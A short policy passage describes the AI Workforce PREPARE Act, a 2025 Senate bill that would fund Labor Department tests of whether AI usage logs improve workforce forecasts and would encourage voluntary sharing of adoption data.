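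Another U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), could fund tests of whether usage logs improve forecasts. It covers low-cost ways for the Labor Department to produce benchmark forecasts, and methods for judging how much useful information each new data collection adds. One such method would be to compare forecasts made with and without the logs. The bill would also encourage companies to share adoption data voluntarily, and it had bipartisan support at the July hearing.
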